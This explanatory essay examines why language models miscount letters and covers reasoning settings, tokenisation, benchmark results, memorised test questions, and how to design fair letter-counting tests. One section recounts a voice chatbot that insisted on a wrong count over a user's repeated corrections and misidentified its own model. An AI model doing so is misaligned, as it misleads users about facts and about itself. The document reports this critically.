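Researchers now use letter counting to check whether a reasoning setting works. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses the task because the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave counting a letter as a standard example of slow, effortful thinking. The paper attributes reliable letter counting to explicit reasoning, not to larger models or fine-tuning. That claim is too strong, since Conde and colleagues brought GPT-4o's error rate below 1% by fine-tuning alone.

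### More letters, more chances to slip

Every written step can go wrong. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of getting through N steps is

(1 − γ)^N

A model with a 1% chance of failing on each letter gets through a ten-letter word about 90% of the time, but through 500 letters less than 1% of the time. The failure rate also seems to rise with the length of the text. When Gemma 4 E4B used reasoning to count five records, it scored 100% in passages of 1,000 tokens and 43.3% in passages of 20,000.

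In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (July 2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier models. They asked seven models to count one character in Wikipedia paragraphs, with 20 paragraphs at each of two lengths and five attempts per paragraph. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 100% at both lengths, while the other six scored 30% or less. Two of those six, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were also reasoning models, and R1 scored only 5% on the shorter paragraphs.

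Most scores were already so low on the shorter paragraphs that longer ones made little difference. Length had a clearer effect on word counting. When the models had to count six different words at once, GPT-4o's score fell from 75% on the shorter paragraphs to 30% on the longer ones, and R1's fell from 95% to 35%. Even o1's score fell below 40% with three or more words in much longer texts.

Malek and colleagues suggest that letters were harder to count than words because of tokenisation. But the letter questions also required much higher counts, since a common letter can occur dozens of times in a paragraph where most words occur once or twice.

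### Practical tasks that depend on single characters

SubTokenTest, a benchmark Hou and colleagues published in January 2026, uses ten practical tasks that require tracking single characters, because few people need to count the r's in a word. They tested nine models on 1,700 questions. The table compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
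|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a word as someone types it, letter by letter | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Work out the final text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Mask the middle digits of phone, card and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
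| Read the structure of a tree diagram typed in characters | 78% | 95% | 43% | 96% |
| Read a map from the puzzle game Sokoban | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Find a row or column of five on a Gomoku board | 53% | 93% | 36% | 97% |
| Find a diagonal of five on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Spot the differences between two pictures typed in characters (score out of 1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

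The first two rows show that writing out the steps helps. The answer to the first task is the word spelled out letter by letter, so even a model without separate reasoning works through the steps as it answers. In the second task, the answer is only the finished text. V3 and GPT-4 used about 20 tokens per question on the two keystroke tasks and never got the second one right.

In the board game Gomoku, a player wins by getting five stones in a line. The tokeniser often merges several neighbouring points of a typed board into one token, which makes it hard for a model to tell which column a stone is in. Spotting a diagonal requires knowing the exact column in five different rows. R1 wrote out each row character by character, which took 13,801 tokens, compared with 2,213 for V3.

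V3 also reasoned before answering the Gomoku questions, with over 2,000 tokens per question, so the comparison is between some reasoning and much more of it. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed far more than the reasoning between those two models.

Reasoning helped less with ciphers and tables. On ciphers, the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 30% to 43%, but the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Many of R1's answers were nearly right but failed because one wrong character in a long message was enough to fail. On tables, R1 aligned the columns less often than V3 did, although it used 36 times as many tokens.

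### How much reasoning is enough

Users can choose how much OpenAI's o4-mini reasons. Hou and colleagues ran it at the high and low settings, and the comparison is cleaner because the model is the same in both.

| Task | High: score | High: tokens | Low: score | Low: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku diagonals | 97% | 15,259 | 42% | 2,310 |
| Gomoku rows and columns | 97% | 10,816 | 77% | 1,827 |
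| Aligned tables | 59% | 23,276 | 34% | 2,436 |
| Ciphers | 38% | 24,118 | 14% | 3,404 |
| Biological sequences | 98% | 3,768 | 86% | 1,447 |
| Keystrokes | 97% | 1,997 | 95% | 676 |
| Masking digits | 88% | 3,563 | 86% | 895 |

The low setting cut the tokens for both kinds of Gomoku question by about 85%, but scores fell 55 points on diagonals and only 20 on rows and columns. On the keystroke and masking tasks, the model did almost as well with a third or a quarter of the tokens. Hou and colleagues call the excess overthinking. In one Gomoku game, R1 used over 12,000 tokens to break up a single row of the board.

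Small models gained much less. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason like R1. It scored 18% on a map-reading task, while the ordinary Qwen of the same size scored 33%. The 32-billion-parameter version improved on the map task from 47% to 80% but did worse on Gomoku.

To test how the amount of reasoning affects results, Hou and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model use an exact number of tokens on the biological sequences. They added the word "Wait" to keep it going when it was about to stop early, and cut it off when it went over. Similarity to the correct answer rose between 256 and 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and fell after that.

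This curve is weak evidence that long reasoning harms accuracy in general. The model got no sequence exactly right in the main test, so the curve measures how close its wrong answers came. Adding "Wait" also pushes a model to question an answer it has already finished, which it might not do if it continued on its own.

Larni and colleagues' tests avoid that problem because they leave the length of the reasoning up to the model. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6 27B's error rate in recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, rose from 4.8% to 11.4%. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well on the easier tasks with or without reasoning.

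Larni and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced but did not remove the effect of tokenisation on word length. For English words of six or more tokens, accuracy was 46% without reasoning and 75% with it. Reasoning may account for only part of this gap, because the two groups contained partly different models. For example, they tested a 2-billion-parameter model only without reasoning.

### When there is nothing to tie a note to

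Counting rows of identical items is the clearest exception to the benefit of reasoning. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with reasoning on and off for 77 of their models. The median change was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Half of the changes fell between a loss of three items and a gain of seven, but some models changed much more.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
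|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Repeat scans of a model vary enough that several of these differences could be noise, though not DeepSeek's gain. DeepSeek's second figure is a minimum because the model reached the 8,192-token output limit before it clearly lost count. Quadrupling that limit for the 16 models with this problem raised the median change only from zero to one item.

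Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the input. In "strawberry", the note "two r's so far" belongs after the letters b, e, r. In a row of a hundred a's, the note "fifty so far" doesn't show which a is the fiftieth, so the model can't find where it stopped.

Some tests were as long as the counting tasks but had a distinct label at every step. In one, the model followed a chain of words in which each word pointed to the next. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical items, followed chains of about 300 links. In another, models tracked objects as they swapped places. With reasoning, 12 of 13 models could follow more swaps. The median gain across all 13 was 4.6-fold, while their counting capacity barely changed.

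This also explains why reasoning helped Shan and colleagues' models so much, since each record was different. A word is more like those records than like a row of a's, because it is short and most of its letters differ from their neighbours.

Dai and Fan also examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the written working. In 247, the model copied the row or wrote out a numbered list and counted that, and the list often stopped at a round number or ran far past the true end. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In another 140, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens.

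Some correct answers didn't follow from the written reasoning. One model stopped counting at 93, then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. But some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the missing steps may have been in text that the researchers couldn't read.

### Finding an item by its position

Reasoning helps larger models with the list questions they did badly on when answering directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues let four Qwen models write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before naming an item's position or the item at a position. The average score of Qwen3.6 35B rose from 63% to 94%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that require counting from the end, where the model had failed on the middle of the list. It still made frequent errors on those questions.

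The 2- and 4-billion-parameter models did no better with reasoning, and sometimes slightly worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't enough to solve the problem, but the 256-token limit may partly explain the result. When Dai and Fan asked Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model from the same family, to count a row of 27 items, it used up 32,768 tokens. If the small models reason at similar length, the limit would have cut them off before they answered. A numbered list of 20 letters would fit into 256 tokens, but only if the model wrote the list and stopped.

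### Whether a direct answer is really direct

Direct answers are harder to separate from reasoning in commercial models. Dai and Fan dropped eight models from their comparison because the provider applied reasoning even when they switched it off. They noticed only because they checked how many tokens each reply used.

A model can also work through a problem in its visible reply. Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a bare number with reasoning off, but in 400 of 460 replies it wrote out its counting in prose anyway. Its measured capacity was at least 320 items with the usual limit of 8,192 tokens, but fell to between 39 and 65 when they limited replies to 128 tokens, too few for the prose to fit. At least some of the high "reasoning off" capacities among the Claude models may therefore reflect written counting, which would make reasoning appear to add less than it does.

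The newest models that Dai and Fan tested include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-5, the newest model in SubTokenTest, scored nearly perfectly on most of its tasks, so later GPT models probably handle ordinary letter questions well when they reason. Those scores don't show how well the later models would answer without reasoning first.

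### What a code tool changes

A model with a code tool can count the r's in "strawberry" by running `"strawberry".count("r")`, which returns 3. The model can copy the word's tokens into the code without knowing which letters they contain, because Python stores text as separate characters and does both the spelling and the counting.

When a model uses a tool, a correct answer shows that it recognised when to use the tool, copied the word, wrote the right instruction and read the result. The answer is weak evidence that the model can spell or count, so Dai and Fan switched tools off for all their capacity measurements.

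A model can still make mistakes when it uses a tool. Python numbers positions from 0, so the seventh letter of "strawberry" is `word[6]`, which is e, and a model that writes `word[7]` gets r. Counting from the end is easier in code, since `word[-4]` gives the fourth letter from the end without needing the word's length.

Writing a Python expression is a different skill from working out its result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 4B short Python expressions to evaluate without running them. On 20 questions of each kind, it was right 93% of the time when the expression indexed from the start of a list and 17% of the time when it indexed from the end. A code tool would evaluate all of them correctly.

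Long inputs are a bigger problem, because the model usually has to retype the text into the tool call. In Dai and Fan's copying test, once rows grew too long to copy exactly, Gemini 3.7 Flash's copies were 50 to 200 items short, and Claude Sonnet 5's were up to 475 items too long. Python would count the items in those copies correctly, but the count would be wrong for the original text. A tool that reads the stored text directly, for example from a file, avoids this problem.

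## What a letter-task score says about general capability

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" can usually count them correctly by spelling the word out or running a line of Python, so it is unclear how much a wrong direct answer should lower estimates of its general capability. Some researchers take such mistakes as a sign of weaknesses that will also affect harder tasks. Others think they happen mostly because models receive text as tokens rather than letters.

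### Two readings of the same mistake

Datta and colleagues lean towards the pessimistic reading. Letter counting is a tiny task with an obvious procedure, and if models can't do it reliably, they argue, more complex reasoning "may rest on unstable foundations". LMentry is based on a similar idea and uses tasks that a primary-school pupil should never get wrong. Hard problems consist largely of easy steps, so a model that makes unpredictable mistakes on them may be less dependable than its exam scores suggest.

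Dai and Fan give the most specific version of this reading. Some long jobs can be split into pieces, and a worker can write a note after each piece and continue from it. Other jobs depend on everything so far, such as forming a hypothesis from all of one's earlier experiments, including the failures. These jobs require a running summary that draws on every step and that no single sentence in the record contains. Dai and Fan call the ability to keep such a summary task modeling, and they propose counting identical items as its simplest case, since no single item contains the total. If they are right, a model that loses count early may also lose track during long autonomous work. They present this as a hypothesis and say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for such work.

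On a charitable reading, a letter-task score measures how well training has filled in information missing from the input, and has little to do with reasoning. As Long stresses in *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, the input doesn't contain the letters. It is as if someone gave you a photograph's catalogue number and asked how many people were in the picture. You might remember, but a wrong answer wouldn't show that you can't count people.

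### Competence and performance

Long before language models existed, psychologists had to decide whether a child, an animal or a machine that failed a test lacked the ability or whether something about the test got in the way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's terms for this distinction. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

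Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in psychologists' puppet shows they stared longer at objects that floated without support, so poor control of their hands had been hiding what they knew. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which Firestone takes as better evidence that the ability is missing.

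Researchers have done the same with letter tasks, and the results differ by task. GPT-4 counted almost perfectly when the items were whole words, so its trouble with letters came at least partly from lack of access to them. Finding an item from the end of a list stayed hard even when the model could see every item, but writing out the steps helped the larger models a lot. Counting a long row of identical symbols is closest to the Nim case, because the model can see every symbol and writing out the steps doesn't raise the median capacity.

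Firestone's demand for "species-fair" comparisons matters here. Dai and Fan compare their models with "a person with a pencil", who has no limit on how many letters they can count, but much of that person's advantage comes from the pencil. Someone who had to count 300 printed a's by eye, without touching the page, would probably lose their place too.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's abilities:

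- The question may demand an extra skill that the tester didn't mean to test.
- The model may not get enough computation before it has to answer.
- Another process inside the network may interfere with the right one.

Webb and colleagues found that models match or beat the average person at letter analogies, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires working out each letter's place in the new order, which models do badly unless they can run code. They attributed the lower scores to this extra demand rather than to a failure to see the analogy.

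Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Which demands are auxiliary in counting the r's in "strawberry" therefore depends on what the tester wants to find out. If the question is whether a model can reason, both spelling and counting are auxiliary. If it is whether the model can keep a running total, only spelling is. If it is what the model knows about its tokens, counting is the auxiliary demand.

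Datta and colleagues claim that small models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The evidence for suppression is thin, but if it happens, it is an example of interference, the third obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe. They would class the error as a failure of performance in a model that has the competence. Datta and colleagues offer the result as a sign of weak foundations, but it would then be a sign that the foundations are there.

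For many purposes it doesn't matter which description is better. Someone relying on a model to check a serial number gets a wrong answer either way. The distinction can also be used to excuse too many failures, because a model's defender can always propose another obstacle. It is useful only when the defender names the obstacle and someone removes it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenisation, prompt format, context length and output limits among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

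### Letters that human readers miss

People also miss letters, even though they can see every one. Alice Healy named the missing-letter effect in 1976, and Koriat and Greenberg (1991) call it one of the most widely replicated findings in reading research. When readers search running text for the letter t, they are more likely to miss it in "the" than in a less common word such as "rather", which contains the same three letters in a row. The Psychonomic Society's *Seeing not just any evil* describes a similar experiment in which people counted the e's in a short text. Their totals were closer to the number of e's in the content words than to the number in the whole text.

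The usual explanation is that readers recognise very common words as units before they get to the letters. Koriat and Greenberg suggest instead that little words such as "the" and "of" help a reader set up the structure of a phrase, then get less attention as the meaning becomes clear. *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* summarises a later model that combines several causes. For example, readers recognise some words out of the corner of the eye, where vision is too blurred to pick out letters, and hardly need to process others because they are so predictable.

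Google's T5 spelled the most common words worst because its tokeniser kept them whole. A person who reads "the" as a unit can miss the t for a related reason, but we don't conclude from this that the person can't read or count.

Human and model letter errors are only partly comparable. A reader who misses a t can look back at the page, while a model has to recall the spelling from memory. The human errors also occur in continuous text, where the reader is attending to the meaning. A literate adult asked about "the" on its own will find the t, but models have failed on single words presented alone.

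### What counting capacity goes with

Miscounting seems to be a poor sign of general weakness, because models that count further don't consistently do better at other things. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with scores on public benchmarks. The correlation was 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, and 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. It was 0.60 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that link disappeared once general capability was accounted for, since stronger models tend to be better at both.

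Three other evaluations correlated more strongly. One is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. To test whether these correlations reflected more than general capability, Dai and Fan controlled for each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

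| Evaluation | Correlation with counting capacity | Models | With general capability held constant | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balrog (playing games) | 0.87 | 16 | 0.07 | 13 |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.80 | 49 | 0.30 | 43 |
| METR time horizon | 0.78 | 27 | 0.74 | 24 |

For the 24 models with all three scores, capacity and time horizon correlate at 0.83. The partial correlations that Dai and Fan report imply that, in this group, the Epoch index correlates at about 0.65 with capacity and 0.90 with the horizon. Putting these into the formula for a partial correlation gives

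(0.83 − 0.65 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.90²)) ≈ 0.74

If the index fully explained the relationship between capacity and horizon, their correlation would be 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585. The actual correlation is well above that, so counting seems to carry some information about long tasks that the index doesn't.

This correlation is the best evidence that a counting limit matters outside counting, but Dai and Fan give several reasons for caution. They found it by screening 66 benchmarks, and a search that wide will turn up some strong correlations by luck. After correcting for that, the chance of such a result without a real link is still below 0.4%. But the result rests on only 24 models, and the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.87. Adding capacity to the index raised the share of time-horizon variation they could predict for unseen developers from 81% to 90%. When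 they resampled the models, the interval for that gain ran from −24 to +30 points, so capacity may not improve the prediction at all.

Individual models can break the pattern. Claude Opus 4 counted to 627 and had a time horizon of 100 minutes, while GPT-5.2 counted to 152 and had a horizon of 352 minutes. Across four releases from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600, so a longer count doesn't explain why those models improved at long tasks.

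Capacity also correlates at 0.69 with a model's total parameter count and at 0.60 with its price, so it may partly measure size. Most of METR's models don't have public parameter counts, so nobody can control for size in the most important comparison.

A more direct test uses Dai and Fan's object-swapping task, which requires tracking a state but no counting. With reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated with its counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models, but at only 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. The link may therefore come from differences between developers more than from a shared ability.

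It is also unclear why a limit on silent counting should affect agents, since agents can write notes. Dai and Fan suggest that a model has to reread its notes and combine them in one pass at each step, so the limit also restricts how many notes it can use. They propose testing this by varying the length of the notes but haven't done so.

All these figures are for rows of identical items. A score on ordinary letter questions may follow general ability less closely, because a model can do well by guessing, as Mistral 7B may have done in *CharBench*.

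### Position practice and reading code

Researchers can also test whether a simple skill matters elsewhere by training it and seeing what else improves. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this with list positions. They built a training set of position questions about invented lists, lines of code and ordinary text that comes in a natural order, with extra weight on questions that count from the end or from another item. They then tested how well the models could evaluate short Python expressions without running them.

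The test has five kinds of expression. The examples below use the list xs = [3, 0, 7, 5], with positions counted from 0, and the scores are for Qwen3.5 4B.

| Kind | Example | Value | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | `xs[1]` | 0 | 93% | 99% |
| From the end | `xs[-2]` | 7 | 17% | 71% |
| Sum as the position | `xs[1+2]` | 5 | 22% | 68% |
| Sort, then look up | `sorted(xs)[2]` | 5 | 23% | 72% |
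| One lookup inside another | `xs[xs[0]]` | 5 | 6% | 44% |
| Average | | | 32.2% | 70.8% |

Before training, the model could look up a letter by its position from the start and could surely add 1 and 2, but its score fell from 93% to 22% when it had to do both in a direct answer. Training helped most where the model had to work out the position before using it.

This supports the idea that position-finding is a shared component of other skills. But list expressions are similar to lists, and some of the practice questions already used lines of code. The researchers also did not test whether the trained model got better at writing or repairing programs.

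The gain also depended on the model and the method. It came from low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, while retraining all the weights raised the score only to 36.2%. With the add-on, Qwen3.5 2B went from 19.2% to 31.4% and Qwen3.6 35B from 43.8% to 52.6%. The test has 100 questions, so chance could explain some of the largest model's gain.

### Miscounted letters beside a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

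Firestone's 2020 list of strange machine failures included systems that solved college-level mathematics but failed at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. The contrast is now far more extreme. In The Argument, Yank-Jacobs asks how models that solve historic maths problems can still miscount the letters in a word.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that year, Dai and Fan found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 lose count within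 a few hundred identical items.

Models from a family that loses count in a row of a's can contribute to deep mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the strong pessimistic view that failures at elementary operations should show up in any long chain of reasoning. A weaker view survives, in which these failures matter when nothing catches them. A proof checker rejects any step that contains a slip, whatever caused it, and the model can try again, but plenty of work has no such checker. A model summarising the outcomes of 300 customer complaints could be wrong by 40 without anyone noticing.

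Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", which Bhatia (2026) explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* as a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do. If abilities are this uneven, performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on others. Failure at letter tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail at mathematics, and success at mathematics is weak evidence that it will get the letters right.

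### A word whose answer the model may have learned

The most common mistake is to test a model on "strawberry" alone. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a student who cheats gets the right answer without the competence, and a model that has seen the question with its answer may do something similar. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. Two months earlier, they had needed only a few attempts to find variants that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 got wrong.

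On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry". Users promptly got it to fail on "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026). "Cranberry" also has three r's, so a model that had learned to answer "three" for any berry would have passed.

In spring 2025, Claude's system prompt, the text that Anthropic places ahead of every conversation, told the model to count letters by "assigning a number to each" before answering, as *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) reports. The instruction was gone in Claude 4, which still answered the strawberry question correctly. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) infers that Anthropic had moved this fix from the prompt into training. If so, the model may have learned the useful general habit of counting step by step,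 or only the answers to some well-known questions, and its correct answer to the strawberry question doesn't distinguish between the two.

A model can also look bad at counting because it has learned a wrong answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) prints the reasoning of a model that correctly finds r's at the third, eighth and ninth letters of "strawberry" but then writes "I always thought strawberry has two Rs". At one point it spells "berry" correctly but drops an r when joining it to "straw", which brings the total to two. It eventually reaches three after repeatedly checking the spelling.

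*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measures how memorising riddles affects models' answers. The researchers gave nine models the first 40% of each riddle and checked how closely they could complete the rest, which shows whether they had met it in training. They also altered the riddles so that the familiar answers no longer applied. Each standard deviation of extra memorisation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the originals and by 0.76 on the altered versions. Starting from a 50% chance of a right answer, that means about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered riddle. Memorising the original made the models worse at the altered version, so a high score on a famous question can come with a lower score on similar ones.

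### One prompt or one symbol

A test that uses only one wording or one kind of item may measure the effect of that choice rather than the model's general capability. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-5.4 counted further than Claude Haiku 4.5 when commas separated the a's, but only about a quarter as far as Haiku when section signs did.

The ranking of all 16 models stayed much the same across forms (an agreement of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings), so a model's average over many forms gives some information about it. Comparing two models on one form may give no information about them, and a screenshot of one reply gives none.

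### Answers with and without working

A model can score very differently when it answers directly than when it writes out its working, as Qwen3.6 35B did on position questions. A ranking that used direct scores for some models and written-working scores for others would be meaningless. Millière and Rathkopf argue more generally that when a model fails with little computation but succeeds with more, the failure isn't reliable evidence that it lacks the ability.

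A tester may not know that a score reflects the model's instructions as well as the model. Anyone who asked Claude to count letters in spring 2025 was testing the model together with the instruction in its system prompt. Without that instruction, the same model might have answered at once and done worse. Both scores are valid, the first as a measure of the product and the second as a measure of the model answering unaided.

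### The "seventeen" clip

In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, and kept giving that answer over Husk's objections, even after spelling the word aloud with all four e's. Landymore (2026) recounts the exchange in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. Earlier in the conversation, the chatbot had said that it ran on GPT-6 and that this model was more or less the smartest there is.

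An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. Many viewers had taken the clip as evidence about OpenAI's best model, but it is no evidence about GPT-6, and the chatbot had misidentified its own model. When Husk asked why a user's repeated objections hadn't triggered a handover, the employee called it a "good point".

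The clip gives a little evidence about GPT-Live-1. The model produced every letter in order, so its error didn't come from an inability to spell. Its five repetitions of "three" are closer to one error than to five, because once a wrong answer is part of a conversation, the model's later replies depend on it. Starting five new conversations would have been a better test.

The product is what matters to a user. People who talk to ChatGPT don't choose which model answers, and Landymore asks how many of them know that a weaker model sometimes answers. The clip is fair evidence of what a customer could get from Voice mode that week.

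### What a sound test would report

A useful report starts with the model's exact version, how the tester accessed it, whether it had tools, and whether there was a system prompt. It gives the reasoning setting and the number of tokens each reply used, because some providers apply reasoning even when a user switches it off. If the model can run with or without reasoning, the report gives both scores.

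The test should use words that the model is unlikely to have seen in this kind of question, including some invented ones. The *Riddle Riddle* check would be easy to adapt. A tester could give a model the first few words of a question and see whether it fills in "strawberry". The correct answers should be spread evenly, and the report should include the score of a program that always answers "one", because that score is high on many word lists.

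Asking several versions of each question helps to locate a failure. The versions below use "orrery" (a mechanical model of the solar system), a word few people have asked a chatbot to spell.

| Version | Question | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How many r's are in "orrery"? | Almost anything |
| Spelling | Spell "orrery" letter by letter. | The model doesn't know the letters |
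| Separated | How many r's are in o, r, r, e, r, y? | Trouble counting, or keeping out the other letters |
| Whole words | How many times does "red" occur in: blue, red, red, green, red, pink? | Trouble counting, with no spelling involved |
| Position | What is the second item from the end of that list? | Trouble with positions |

A model that passes every version except the plain one can probably identify the letters and count them, but can't do both at once without writing anything down.

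A score based on few questions is imprecise. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 20 questions will typically fall within about 13 points of 90% (the margin is roughly 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20)). On 500 questions the margin is under 3 points. Testers should ask each question in several wordings and report the range of scores across them as well as the average. If they compare the model with people, the people should answer under similar conditions, which means quickly and without a pencil when the model has to answer directly.

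Repeated counting tests can identify which model a company is actually serving, something the "seventeen" clip got wrong. Dai and Fan found that the length at which a model loses count and the particular wrong answers it gives around that length are, together, distinctive enough to identify the model.
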